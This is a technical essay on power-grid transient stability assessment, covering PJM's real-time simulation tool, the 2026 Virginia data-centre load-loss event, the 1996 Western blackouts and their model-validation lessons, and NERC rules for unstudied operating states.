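Engineers can also run many simulations in advance and train a program to predict a fault's outcome from the state of the grid before the fault, which avoids physics calculations at the moment of decision. Tokyo Electric and Toshiba tried this long before modern machine learning. *Fast transient stability calculation by pattern recognition method* describes a classifier that combined a few measured voltages and generator outputs into one number and compared it with a threshold, for several hundred specified faults. But by 2005 Tada and colleagues at Tokyo Electric had ruled out artificial intelligence for screening contingencies because they judged that it could not meet their five requirements.

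Later predictors are far more capable. *AI-Based Faster-Than-Real-Time Stability Assessment of Large Power Systems*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used a model of the western North American grid with more than 20,000 buses and test cases adapted from actual dispatches. The trained program estimated critical clearing times in less than 0.2 milliseconds. The study reports that the estimates were accurate and that the method has great potential for real-time use.

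Speed is no longer the obstacle, but Wu and colleagues name three others in *Beyond Energy Functions and Numerical Integration*: the training data take a lot of resources to produce, the reasoning is hard to inspect, and a predictor trained on one grid adapts poorly to new situations or to another grid. The last is the most serious for an operator, because stability checks matter most during unusual combinations of outages, which the training data cover least. A predictor also lacks the conservative bias of the controlling-point method, whose errors should fall on the safe side when its assumptions hold. It could still be useful for deciding which contingencies to simulate first, since an error in the order is less serious than an error in judging whether the grid is stable.

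### What control rooms adopted

Energy methods came close to daily use several times. *Direct stability analysis of electric power systems using energy functions* (1995) describes on-line demonstrations on two power systems. BC Hydro in Canada developed an on-line module that calculated stability margins, and Chang, Corns and colleagues reported tests on thousands of cases in *BC Hydro's on-line transient stability assessment (TSA) model development, analysis and post-processing*. In 2000, however, Avila Rosales and colleagues wrote that no control centre had yet put a transient stability function into service. Five years later Vittal and colleagues found six suppliers with finished products, including Bigwood and the University of Liège, but most stability limits still came from conservative studies done in advance.

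Among the hybrids, SIME has the best-documented use by a grid company. *Fast contingency screening for online transient stability monitoring and assessment*, by Lee, Kwon and colleagues, describes a version implemented to monitor the grid of the Korean utility KEPCO. This version saves time by identifying the critical group of generators early in each simulation, and it checks only the first swing. The Southern California Edison tool remained a prototype, and the Oak Ridge predictor remained a research result.

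Control rooms turned to simulation for their main stability assessments, largely because computing became much cheaper. In a test that Del Rosso and colleagues reported in 2014, each contingency took at most 49 processor-seconds to simulate. TEPCO-BCU had needed 18 seconds on a smaller model and an older processor. The difference hardly matters when hundreds of processors run in parallel, and full simulation doesn't require simplified exciter models or a search for the right equilibrium point. PJM, whose engineer had taken part in the TEPCO-BCU test, now simulates thousands of faults in its control room.

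## PJM: simulating thousands of faults in the control room

PJM operates the largest electric grid in the United States, which reaches from the Atlantic coast to Chicago. Its engineers used to run stability studies by hand about once a year, and its dispatchers followed the resulting limits. Tong and Wang (2006), in *Design of a DSA Tool for Real Time System Operations*, reported that PJM and the Canadian company Powertech Labs had installed a simulator in the control room. They called it the first real-time tool for transient stability on a system that large. PJM calls it Transient Stability Assessment, or TSA.

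### From a snapshot to a verdict

The most detailed account of the tool is a chapter by Manno and Sexauer (2021), *Use of Voltage Stability Assessment and Transient Stability Assessment Tools at PJM*. PJM's state estimator estimates the state of the grid about once a minute, and TSA uses every fifth estimate. Each estimate contains every generator's output, the load at each point and the lines in service. To simulate motion, TSA adds other data, mainly the inertia and controls of more than 3,000 generators. It also accounts for voltage regulators and stabilisers that are out of order. Plant operators report the actual status of these devices to PJM, whose staff check the reports by hand before TSA uses them. A planning study instead assumes that the devices are in their usual state.

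Tong and Wang reported 3,000 contingencies for TSA. By 2021 TSA had about 1,500, compared with about 7,000 in the simpler program that checks line loadings and voltages after an outage without simulating swings. The two TSA figures may not count the same thing, because one outage can become several simulated faults. TSA places a fault at each end of a line, so an ordinary line needs two simulations. A line that also feeds a transformer partway along needs six.

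The list has two kinds of fault. One is a short circuit across all three phases, which the protection clears normally by removing a single element. The other is a short circuit from one phase to ground, which is electrically milder but lasts longer because a breaker fails and backup protection has to clear it. TSA uses the actual clearing time of a piece of equipment where PJM has it, and otherwise a default for the company and voltage level. If a default is shorter than the actual clearing time, the limits that depend on it are too high.

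Four servers share the work among 128 parallel processes, each of which handles about 13 contingencies. According to PJM (2026), in the current version of its transmission operations manual, TSA applies three tests:

- The generators must stay in step with one another.
- Their later swings must die away with a damping of at least 3 percent, measured between 10 and 15 seconds into the simulation. At 3 percent, each swing is about 17 percent smaller than the one before.
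- Voltages must recover to at least 70 percent of their nominal value after 2.5 seconds.

When a contingency fails the stability or damping check, the software calculates a remedy. Usually the remedy is to lower a particular generator's output, but sometimes the generator only needs to supply more reactive power, which supports the voltage.

At first, TSA tested only the first swing. It did not test damping, which depends on how large groups of generators interact, because PJM's model did not yet have enough detail, especially beyond PJM's own borders. PJM added a damping test as the model improved. It still runs extra simulations to confirm a poor damping result before relying on it.

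### Why simulate everything

A single simulation run gives all three results that TSA checks: whether the generators survive the initial swing, the damping 10 seconds later and the voltage recovery time. PJM could have used energy margins instead, as in the TEPCO-BCU test published a year before Tong and Wang's paper, but an energy function of that kind shows only whether the generators survive the initial swing. TEPCO-BCU also had to simplify the models of exciters and stabilisers, which a simulation can include in detail.

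Britain's National Grid gave similar reasons for choosing software from the same supplier. Li, Bradley and Howell, writing in *Use of Voltage Stability Assessment and Transient Stability Assessment Tools* (Nuthalapati, ed., 2021), call time-domain simulation the most accurate and flexible approach in the industry. British rules set standards for both damping and synchronism, and require detailed models of generator controls. National Grid therefore considered energy methods suitable only for initial screening of cases.

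National Grid could still get stability margins, though, because Powertech's software calculates one from each simulation with the extended equal-area criterion, much as SIME does.

National Grid simulates more than 2,000 contingencies, which cover every credible fault on its high-voltage network. Its control engineers had asked for this because the growth of wind power was making their old list of critical faults unreliable, and they worried most about areas where nobody had found a stability problem before. PJM, by contrast, generally simulates faults within about three buses of generators that planning studies have already identified as vulnerable. This saves a lot of computing, but it makes TSA dependent on the offline studies to identify those generators.

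### What real-time limits gain

PJM's offline limits use worst-case assumptions because a single number in a manual has to hold under many conditions. TSA has to cover only current conditions, so its limits tend to be higher. In the single-generator example, an offline study that assumed a 13 percent weaker connection would set the limit at about 1.05 per unit instead of 1.17. If the connection is at full strength, the real-time limit for a 1,000-megawatt plant is about 120 megawatts higher than the offline one.

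Manno and Sexauer say that the conservative limits raised costs to customers, since PJM had to replace the restricted output with more expensive generation. They don't estimate the savings, which may be modest across the whole grid, since stability is generally not a limiting constraint there, according to PJM's manual. The second advantage concerns combinations of outages that offline studies missed, since no set of studies can include them all. When one of these arose, PJM's planners had to build a new model of it by hand before they could give the dispatchers a limit.

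A higher limit also leaves less room for a modelling mistake. Dispatchers and transmission owners were wary of TSA at first, because an error could let a plant run beyond its safe capability. PJM compared TSA's limits with the offline ones for a long time, and used TSA only in areas where the comparison was complete and the transmission owner accepted the results. Such comparisons can reveal errors in the software or its input data. They are less useful for finding an error in a generator model that both TSA and the offline studies use, because finding one takes a recording of a real disturbance.

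### Limits on interfaces

Tong and Wang wrote that TSA calculated stability limits for key interfaces as well as for plants. In PJM's current manual, TSA mainly covers generators with known stability problems, and a separate program calculates the interface limits from voltage. Historically, much of PJM's cheap generation was in the west and its largest cities were in the east, with a few long lines across the Appalachians connecting them. Voltage became a problem on those lines before overheating did.

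The voltage program also runs about every five minutes. It starts from the latest snapshot and raises generation on one side of an interface and load on the other, in steps of roughly 500 megawatts. It stops when a contingency would push a voltage outside its limits or leave the equations with no solution. PJM has ten such interfaces, and its dispatch software chooses plant outputs that keep the flow on each one below its limit.

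Before changing any power plant's output, dispatchers can look for a cheaper way to raise the interface limit with a companion program from Bigwood Systems, one of the developers of TEPCO-BCU. The program searches for capacitor banks to switch or transformer settings to change.

### When TSA reports an instability

Manno and Sexauer describe how real-time dispatchers check an alarm themselves before acting on it. The dispatchers confirm that the contingency makes sense for the grid's present state and is near the generators that TSA has flagged. They check that the state estimator's figures for those generators are plausible and look for the event that caused the alarm, such as a line that has just tripped. Where they can, they also compare TSA's limit with the offline limit in the manual. If the result passes these checks, they order the affected generator to make the reduction that TSA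 recommends.

The checks mostly cover the simulation's input. A dispatcher can see that a generator's estimated output is absurd or that a fault is in the wrong place, but has no quick way to tell whether the simulated swing is right. For harder cases, PJM keeps engineers on call, who also run the offline studies and maintain the limits in the manuals. Dispatchers train on the tool once every three years, partly with simulated alarms.

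Choosing which generator to reduce is simple when only one is at risk. When several share a limit, under PJM's *Manual 11* (2020), the dispatch software keeps their combined output below it and uses the cheapest units first. Under the current operations manual, however, if an owner agreed to a restriction when connecting a plant, PJM reduces that plant first.

The manual's section on stability limits doesn't specify how many minutes the reduction may take. It says PJM should tell the plant's owner about the limit "as quickly as possible", and before the day-ahead market closes when practical. Planned outages allow more time. PJM (2019) described how engineers study the outage in TSA two days ahead, give the owner the limit a day ahead, and monitor the plant's output and the TSA limit in real time.

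Which limit applies depends on the circumstances:

| Situation | Limit that PJM uses |
|---|---|
| Planned outage | The limit from a TSA study |
| Unplanned outage | The offline limit, until TSA has completed a real-time run |
| Long TSA failure, no new problem | The last limit that TSA calculated |
| Long TSA failure, new problem | The offline limit |

According to the manual, TSA and the offline studies can be expected to give different limits, and TSA's are usually less restrictive because they reflect real conditions. Dispatchers don't have to use the lower limit. The offline limit serves as a comparison, but the manual's stability section doesn't specify how large a gap should make a dispatcher distrust TSA. After an unplanned outage, the dispatcher starts from the stricter limit as a precaution and relaxes it once TSA has simulated the new network.

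PJM also has identical installations of the tool in two data centres in case one fails, and regularly switches between them to make sure both work. In March 2025, PJM revised another manual to add TSA to its list of reliability assessments (PJM, 2025).

### Shedding generators automatically

PJM's remedy requires the generator to run at a lower output for as long as the risk lasts, even if the fault never happens. Chubu Electric, the utility that serves the Nagoya region of Japan, took a different approach in the 1990s. Its computers also simulate a list of faults on the present grid every five minutes. For each fault that would cause instability, they select generators to disconnect and send the selection to automatic equipment, which disconnects those generators within a fraction of a second if the fault occurs. The remaining generators are then more likely to stay in step, because less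 power has to flow through the weakened network.

The scheme lets plants run at full output until a fault happens. But nobody can review the decision at that moment, so Chubu's operators have to trust their simulations and communication links in advance. A modelling error could disconnect too few generators or the wrong ones. PJM's dispatchers have time to question a result because they act before the fault. Both methods need a model that includes everything that will react to the fault.

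### Virginia, 22 July 2026

Northern Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. The local utility, Dominion, serves two clusters there with maximum loads of about 4,250 and 2,190 megawatts. On the morning of 22 July 2026, a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled loose from its metal sleeve. The sleeve had overheated, apparently because of badly tightened bolts, and the loose conductor caused a short circuit between two phases.

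The protection worked as designed and cleared the fault in two to three cycles, or at most 0.05 seconds. Breakers on such lines then reclose automatically, in case the cause was temporary. This fault was permanent, so each attempt re-created the short circuit until the protection cleared it again. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented PJM's findings together with this preliminary timeline from Dominion:

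| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line opens, recloses at once and trips again |
| 07:56:25 to 07:56:30 | The breakers at the two ends reclose in turn and open again |
| 07:56:33 | Data centres drop 2,970 MW of load |
| 07:57:25 to 07:57:30 | The breakers reclose once more and lock open |
| 07:57:40 | Data centres drop another 1,099 MW, and a capacitor bank opens |
| 07:57:54 to 07:58:14 | Two more capacitor banks open |
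| 07:59:05 to 07:59:55 | Two reactors, which lower the voltage, connect |

The data centres switched to their own backup generators without losing power, but the grid still lost several gigawatts of demand. It was the largest such transfer PJM had experienced. Similar events in the same area on 10 July 2024 and 17 February 2025 had each removed about 1,500 megawatts.

With less load, the grid had too much generation, and the frequency rose from about 60 Hz to 60.092 Hz. PJM went from a shortage of 246 megawatts to a surplus of 3,928 megawatts within a minute, and its exports to neighbouring grids rose from 2,119 to 5,304 megawatts within 30 seconds. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* that a private sensor network picked up voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago.

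Voltage also rose, because lightly loaded lines need less support than the capacitor banks were providing. According to PJM, this high voltage led the second group of data centres to leave the grid. The voltage dip from the last failed reclosing may also have contributed, since it came ten seconds before they left. The recorded times conflict, as PJM's load reading reached its low point at 07:56:45, almost a minute before the time Dominion recorded for the second loss. Totals for the lost load range from 3,779 megawatts on PJM's meters to 4,069 megawatts for the two losses added together. Dominion puts the fall in its own load at 3,869 megawatts, or 22 percent.

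PJM's dispatchers ordered power plants to reduce output and used reactive equipment to lower the voltage. Some of Dominion's capacitor banks tripped automatically on high voltage, and its operators took further action. The imbalance was back within its permitted range in nine minutes (the rules allow 30), and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

Generators also helped lower the voltage when their regulators reduced excitation. Dominion's slides show a response of −266 megavars (the unit of reactive power) at a nearby plant and −150 at one further away. But lower excitation weakens a generator's tie to the grid. If a second fault had struck near one of these plants before conditions returned to normal, the plant's stability margin would probably have been smaller than TSA had calculated from the previous snapshot.

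In August PJM reported that the event had no significant reliability impacts, but by November it was describing "serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid". The August description fits what happened, because the frequency never came close to a dangerous level. The November description makes more sense as a judgement about the next event, because this loss was two and a half times as large as those in 2024 and 2025, and more data centres are coming.

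### Why the simulations left it out

On the network side, the event was close to a standard contingency, with a short circuit, normal clearing and the loss of one line, but the data centres' response made it unusual. POWER Magazine's *Ride-Through* summarises NERC's investigation of the 2024 event, which found that customers' own protection, rather than utility equipment, had disconnected all of the load that was lost. That protection detects abnormal voltage and switches a site to backup power to keep the servers safe. Each owner has good reason to do this, but a single fault can expose hundreds of nearby buildings to the same voltage dip at the same time.

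TSA's detailed models are mainly of generators. The state estimator supplies the load, as the amount of power customers are drawing just before the fault. To predict what happened in July, a simulation would also have needed the voltage at which each data centre transfers to backup power, how long it waits before doing so, and when it returns to the grid. Utilities don't automatically have this information. At the time, data centres were not subject to NERC's reliability standards, and NERC was still drafting rules on the data planners should collect about how these loads trip and recover.

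The first data centres disconnected 24 seconds after the initial fault, when several attempts to reclose the line had already failed. This suggests repeated voltage dips mattered more than the depth of any single dip, although the investigation isn't finished. TSA measures damping up to 15 seconds into a simulation, and its standard faults end when the breakers clear them. Even with a model of the data centres, a 15-second simulation of one fault would probably have missed this sequence.

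TSA's voltage test would not have raised an alarm either. It accepts a voltage of 70 percent after 2.5 seconds, which may be enough for the generators to recover. PJM's proposed rules for data centres treat anything below 90 percent as a disturbance. A simulated fault could therefore pass the test even though the voltage is low enough to make data centres switch to their backup supplies. TSA also concentrates on faults near vulnerable generators, so it could leave out a fault in the middle of a data-centre cluster.

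N-1 planning normally treats the loss of a line and the loss of thousands of megawatts of load as separate events, but here the first led to the second. Engineers can at least use the July recordings to test new load models against a real case, much as they used the 1996 blackouts to test generator models in the West.

PJM has had a similar problem with wind and solar plants, whose inverters used to disconnect during minor disturbances because their settings were too sensitive. PJM and its members adopted voluntary guidelines for the inverters in 2019. After the July event, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, compared the data centres to those inverters and said, "we feel they are disconnecting too early".

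### New rules for data centres

Regulators were already working on the issue. According to Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, on 4 May 2026, with responses due by 3 August. Such an alert lists essential actions and requires recipients to report back, but it is not a permanent standard. On 18 June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves both NERC's standards and PJM's terms of service, ordered PJM to show whether its rules for large loads were adequate. On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, FERC told NERC to file a first set of enforceable standards for computational loads by the end of the year. NERC's draft definition of these loads includes sites used for cloud software, AI training and cryptocurrency mining.

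Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November. Wharton said in August that, under NERC's drafts, the first phase would require utilities to set connection requirements for computational sites. Planners would have to specify the data they need to model those sites, including how the sites trip, ride through disturbances and recover. Owners and operators of sites of at least 50 megawatts, connected at 100 kilovolts or more, would have to register with NERC. A minimum standard for riding through disturbances was to follow in 2027.

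Better data would help TSA predict a loss of load, but would not prevent it. A dispatcher who learned that one fault could disconnect 3,800 megawatts of load would have few good ways to prevent the loss. Reducing a generator's output, TSA's usual remedy, doesn't make a data centre less sensitive to voltage. In September, PJM's head of system operations, David Souder, told its Planning Committee, "This type of operation is unsustainable" (PJM, 2026).

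PJM therefore wants to change how the data centres behave. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) proposed that month that a data centre must keep drawing its normal power while the voltage stays between 90 and 110 percent of nominal. During a deeper dip it may draw less, but it must return to more than 90 percent of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering. It must also keep its consumption within 10 percent of the earlier level while the frequency stays between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz. The July peak of 60.092 Hz was far inside that range.

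The voltage rule in that presentation is a curve for a single disturbance. Dominion addresses the repeated dips more directly by requiring large electronic loads to show that they can ride through at least six automatic reclosing attempts, each lasting 50 to 70 milliseconds. American Electric Power (AEP), another PJM transmission owner, asks them to ride through at least two consecutive voltage excursions. A site whose protection counts dips could meet AEP's minimum and still disconnect during a sequence like the one in July.

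PJM (2026) filed its proposal with FERC on 16 November and asked for the rules to take effect on 16 January 2027. They would apply to computational loads of 50 megawatts or more. New sites would have to demonstrate compliance before connecting, and existing sites would have a year to do so. The Texas grid operator, which uses stability software similar to PJM's, exempts many data centres that were connected or under contract by November 2025. Including existing sites is important for PJM because it already serves about 10 gigawatts of these loads. It expects to add up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030.

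PJM says compliance with the proposed rules would have reduced the effects of the July event. That is plausible, since the fault cleared normally and the grid could still supply the sites. How much the rules will help depends on whether the real protection settings match what owners report, which a simulation alone can't establish. Even if FERC accepts PJM's dates, existing data centres will have until January 2028 to comply. Until then, another ordinary line fault could disconnect gigawatts of load.

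## The 1996 Western blackouts: when the simulation said stable

The western North American grid, which runs from British Columbia and Alberta to northern Mexico, broke up twice in 1996, on 2 July and 10 August. Both times, the main flows were within their limits. While PJM's simulations left out how data centres react to repeated faults, the simulations behind these limits were wrong about more ordinary equipment, including hydro plants, a direct-current line and customers' air conditioners.

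Much of the power came from dams in Canada and the Pacific Northwest. It went south over the California–Oregon Intertie, a set of three 500-kilovolt lines, and over a separate direct-current line to Los Angeles. In most years the rivers drop around the end of June, before California's demand peaks. In 1996 they stayed high through August, so the lines carried heavy flows in the hottest weeks.

### 2 July: an unstudied combination of flows

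The Western Systems Coordinating Council (WSCC), which set reliability criteria for the region, investigated both blackouts. According to its report on the first, which the Bonneville Power Administration (2023) released after a records request, the blackout began with a fault that should have stayed minor. At 2:24 p.m. Mountain time, current jumped to a tree from a 345-kilovolt line running from the Jim Bridger power plant in Wyoming to Idaho. Protective equipment disconnected the line in a twentieth of a second, but a faulty relay also opened a parallel line, leaving only one of the three lines in service. An automatic scheme then shut down two of the plant's four generators, as designed.

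Other plants made up the missing 1,000 megawatts, and the extra power flowing toward Idaho pulled down voltages there and in southern Oregon. Over the next 23 seconds two more lines tripped, one because of another faulty relay. The lines into Boise tripped next, then the California–Oregon Intertie, and the grid split into five islands. More than 2 million customers lost power, about a tenth of the region's total. Losses across the five islands totaled roughly 11,850 megawatts.

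The investigators found that transfers had been "within known limits", but that nobody had anticipated or studied that day's combination of record demand in Idaho and Utah, high river flows and heavy transfers in several directions. NERC's reviewers thought the companies had complied well with its policies as far as they knew, but had "unknowingly" violated the one against a complete shutdown.

The next afternoon, current jumped to the same tree and the same relay failed again. This time operators had already reduced transfers, and another generator at the Brownlee dam in western Idaho was back in service. The voltage around Boise settled at first, but then Brownlee's operators saw alarms showing that their generators had reached their excitation limits, and they reduced voltage support. That relieved the plant but lowered the voltage in Boise. Engineers had not finished studying the new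 conditions, but Idaho Power's dispatchers had seen what happened the day before. They recognised the danger and cut off some customers by hand, which kept the disturbance within their own system.

### 10 August: growing swings

After the July blackout, four companies worked out a new limit for the California–Oregon Intertie. One was Bonneville, the federal agency that runs most of the Northwest's high-voltage grid. Other WSCC members gave the new limit only a cursory review. According to the WSCC's report on the second blackout, reprinted in the House Committee on Resources' *Bonneville/Western U.S. Power Outage* (1997), the intertie was carrying 4,350 megawatts that afternoon, 390 below the limit of 4,740.

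| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:06 | The Big Eddy–Ostrander line trips after current jumps to a tree |
| 14:52 | The John Day–Marion line trips the same way and takes the Marion–Lane line with it |
| 15:42:37 | The Keeler–Allston line, carrying 1,300 MW, sags toward a tree and trips, and the Pearl–Keeler line goes with it |
| 15:47:29 to 15:47:36 | Two lower-voltage lines parallel to Keeler–Allston trip |
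| 15:47:37 | Generators at the McNary dam begin to disconnect |
| 15:48:52 | The California–Oregon Intertie opens |

The Keeler–Allston line was carrying 1,406 amps when it tripped, less than half its summer rating of 2,900. The rating assumes the space under the line is clear, but Bonneville had fallen behind on trimming trees. The power shifted to other lines, overloading some, and voltages fell. The thirteen generators at McNary, on the Columbia River, responded by producing unsustainable levels of reactive power for almost five minutes. Faulty protection in their exciters then began to disconnect them, although they were designed to stay connected and provide less voltage support.

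Generators in the north and south of the grid began to swing against each other about once every four seconds. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) calculated the damping of these swings from recordings. At first it was close to zero, so the swings stayed about the same size. By the end it was −7.62 percent, which made each swing about 60 percent larger than the one before. At the Oregon–California border, the swings reached about 1,000 megawatts in power and 60 kilovolts in voltage before the voltage collapsed and protection opened the intertie.

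The grid broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers, with a combined load of 30,489 megawatts, lost power for between several minutes and about nine hours. Much of the loss resulted from events after the separation. In California and the Southwest, automatic equipment cut off customers to match the remaining supply, as intended, but then about 20,000 megawatts of generation also tripped. A scheme that would have split the grid in a more controlled way was out of service.

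### What the dispatchers knew

Bonneville's dispatchers knew about the lines they lost at 14:06 and 14:52. They judged each loss minor because the lines had carried little power, so they adjusted voltages but didn't change the transfers. But lightly loaded lines also support voltage, and the losses together weakened that support. Neighbouring companies had little chance to react. Bonneville's witness at a California hearing said it was possible that nobody had received notice of the first two losses, Public Utilities Fortnightly reported.

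Until 15:42, every voltage and line loading was within its established limit. The dispatchers didn't know that losing Keeler–Allston would start a cascade, which meant that the grid no longer met the N-1 rule. The investigators blamed inadequate studies, but people in the industry already had several of the relevant facts:

- On 13 July, Pearl–Keeler and Keeler–Allston had gone out together and pushed a parallel line to 109 percent of its rating.
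- In May, planners preparing a 1997 upgrade had presented a study of the Keeler–Allston outage and the overloads it could cause. Their full report was still unfinished in August.
- Some of McNary's generators had also tripped on 2 July, but the companies set the new intertie limit without taking this into account.
- The Dalles, another dam on the Columbia, was running only 5 of its 22 generators, because much of the water had to bypass the turbines to protect young salmon. The studies had not allowed for the lost voltage support.

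Recordings from the grid also showed signs of trouble. In a comment printed with the paper by Kosterev and colleagues, John Hauer of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory put the damping of the north–south swing at 8.4 percent that morning, 3.7 percent after the 14:52 line loss and 3.5 percent after Keeler–Allston tripped. PJM now requires at least 3 percent in its simulator, so both afternoon figures would just have passed. Slides from the Santa Fe Institute wiki give a more worrying estimate. Based on small random fluctuations in the flow, they show damping falling from 7.0 to 1.2 percent before the separation. Hauer recommended that control rooms use such measurements in real time.

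The dispatchers had six minutes to act after Keeler–Allston tripped. They asked power plants for as much reactive power as possible and considered reducing the flow to California. Randall Hardy, the head of Bonneville, told the House Committee on Resources that The Dalles could have sent the water back through its turbines within a minute or two. He thought this would probably have prevented the blackout, but neither the dispatcher nor the plant operator had the authority to do it.

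### Rebuilding the event in a simulation

Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt of Bonneville tested whether the industry's models could reproduce the August instability. They matched the simulated grid to the flows recorded just before the last lines tripped, then applied the same sequence of events. They modelled the equipment's behaviour with the WSCC's standard data, which individual utilities had supplied.

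The simulated swings died away, and engineers at Powertech Labs put the standard model's damping at 8.1 percent. The simulation also failed to reproduce the real voltage decline. Its direct-current line delivered steady power, and its frequency dipped only 60 percent as far as in the recordings.

The Bonneville team made five changes:

1. They replaced the simple model of the direct-current line with one that included its four converters and their controls. As the voltage swung, the real converters kept hitting their limits, and the line's power began to swing too.
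2. They added automatic generation control, which raises the output of selected plants to restore frequency and scheduled flows. After McNary tripped, it drew most of the replacement power from dams further north, so more power had to travel a long way over weakened lines. Simulations of this kind usually left it out.
3. They stopped large steam turbines from responding immediately to the fall in frequency. Many real boilers need minutes to respond.
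4. They gave the plants on the lower Columbia their actual voltage controls. Some had limiters that reduced their support, two operated in a mode that provided little, and operators had turned one down by hand.
5. They replaced the simple formula for customers' loads in the Northwest and Canada with a mixture that included electric motors, since it was a hot Saturday with many air conditioners and irrigation pumps running.

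In the standard data, much of this equipment helped the grid more than it did in reality. The first four changes still left too much damping, and only the new loads brought the simulation close to the recordings:

| Stage | Recorded frequency and damping | Revised simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the swings | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After the northern dams raised output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
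| Just before separation | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

Hauer pointed out that a WSCC working group had reported most of these modelling problems years earlier. Between 1988 and 1994 it had found that planners underestimated the risk of slow swings on this intertie and used turbine models that were too optimistic. Kosterev and colleagues agreed that the WSCC had approved recommendations from its modelling groups without carrying them out.

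### Two models that fit the same event

The Powertech engineers, Kip Morison, Solomon Yirga and Prabha Kundur, had also reproduced the growing swings, but without modelling motors. Instead, they assumed that more of the load draws the same power whatever the voltage, which sharply reduces damping. In their view, the direct-current line and automatic generation control had some effect but were not the fundamental cause. The loads and the generators' excitation controls mattered most, and the instability would have occurred even with voltages much closer to normal.

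Kosterev and colleagues replied that there are different ways to make a simulation produce growing swings. They objected that Powertech had chosen its loads to get the right result, without regard to what customers were using, and had adjusted a setting on the direct-current line with no physical justification. They had a point, but their own mixture of loads was also an estimate, based on what was probably running on a hot Saturday, and they had added it because the simulation still didn't match.

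The disagreement affects both the choice of remedy and the limits operators set. In Powertech's model, retuning the stabilisers at three plants in southern California would have prevented the instability. In Bonneville's, either adding capacitors in the Northwest or keeping McNary connected would have prevented it. Any of these changes might have worked, but two models that give the same result for 10 August can give different limits for a cold evening in January, when customers use different appliances. A single recording isn't enough to determine which model to trust, because a model can match it when too much damping from one component offsets too little from another.

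Testing the same model against other events without readjusting it gives better evidence. Hauer asked whether the revised model also reproduced earlier trips at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, but the printed reply gave no such comparison. Engineers later compared simulations with a different western disturbance, on 14 June 2004. In *Model Validation Studies for a Disturbance Event That Occurred on June 14*, Agrawal and Kosterev still described many component models as "at best approximate". Loads remain the hardest part to model. In 2013 slides hosted online by NASPI (2016), a group that promotes synchronised grid measurements, Kosterev explained that engineers can tune load models to reproduce past events, but that these models can predict future behaviour "only in principle, and not in detail".

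### Lower limits, new alarms and routine tests

Operators couldn't wait for this work, so utilities and government officials held an emergency meeting on 12 August and cut the California–Oregon Intertie's limit from 4,800 to 3,200 megawatts until new studies were complete. With the lower limit, Pacific Gas and Electric did not know that morning whether it could supply everyone, because California expected record demand and several large plants were still out of service after the blackout. The agencies in charge suspended the salmon measures at The Dalles, which raised the dam's output from about 400 to 1,200 megawatts. The extra voltage support let operators allow 3,600 megawatts on the intertie for a few days.

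Hardy expected to return to 3,600 megawatts or a little more once engineers had repaired and tested McNary's exciters. In the meantime, Bonneville and the California utilities told dispatchers that when something looked wrong they should, in Hardy's words, "cut schedules first, ask questions afterwards". Dispatchers had previously tended to look for the cause before reducing transfers.

Bonneville also gave its dispatchers two new alarms. One warned when the dams on the lower Columbia were running short of reactive power, which no alarm had done on 10 August. The other measured the angle between distant points on the grid. The angle between Grand Coulee in the north and Malin on the California border had jumped from 59 to 69 degrees when Keeler–Allston tripped. An angle alarm doesn't depend on a model of the generators or loads, but someone still has to decide which angle is dangerous.

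Improving the models became a long-term programme. The WSCC introduced baseline tests for western power plants, with mandatory updates every five years, and used the results to check its models, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). The investigators had also asked for better recorders at the points where the grid might separate. In a review 30 years later, NASPI (2026) noted that the West had no synchronised wide-area monitoring in 1996, so engineers lacked detailed information on each region's part in the swings. Its slides include another kind of check, from July 2011, in which operators briefly switched in the braking resistor at the Chief Joseph dam and recorded the voltage swing at Malin.

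Modelling errors also affected the limits directly. For summer 1997, the poor standard model of the direct-current line lowered the permitted transfer by 150 megawatts, so the weak model reduced capacity instead of hiding a risk.

### The rule on unknown operating states

The WSCC recommended that Bonneville train dispatchers and give them guidelines for unusual conditions in which they have no instructions to follow. NERC's stricter rule for this situation, *TOP-004-0*, took effect in April 2005. It defined an unknown operating state as any state "for which valid operating limits have not been determined". An operator in such a state was in an emergency and had 30 minutes to return the grid to proven limits.

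The standard was part of NERC's first set, which largely rewrote its older operating policies, so the idea may predate 2005. The rule closely fits the 1996 blackouts and resembles the WSCC's recommendation, but it may not have come from either. The August 2003 blackout in the eastern United States and Canada had also given NERC a more recent reason to tighten its rules.

The rule is useful because the operator doesn't have to estimate the risk. On 10 August, dispatchers could not have calculated the chance of a collapse, but they could have checked whether any study covered the grid with those three lines out. If Bonneville had declared an unknown state at 14:52, the 30 minutes would have ended at 15:22, twenty minutes before Keeler–Allston tripped. If it had waited for that line to trip, 30 minutes would have been too long, because the grid broke up in six minutes.

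But dispatchers have to notice when the grid is in a state that no one has studied, and Bonneville's dispatchers had judged each lost line unimportant. The grid is never in exactly the same state twice, so under a strict reading of the rule, almost every state would count as unknown. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and that takes some of the knowledge the missing study would have provided.

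The operator also needs a proven limit to which flow can be reduced. On 10 August, flow on the intertie was already below a limit that engineers had revised only weeks before. Reducing flow can also cause a shortage, as it did on 12 August, and in some conditions operators might have to cut off customers to guard against an instability that would never have happened. Even so, a temporary shortage is usually easier to control than a cascading failure across half a continent.

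NERC retired the last version of TOP-004 at the end of March 2017. Its current standard for real-time operations, TOP-001, relies on the assessments made every 30 minutes rather than a separate category for unknown states. These assessments cover whatever state the grid is in, so operators no longer have to recognise an unusual state before someone studies it.

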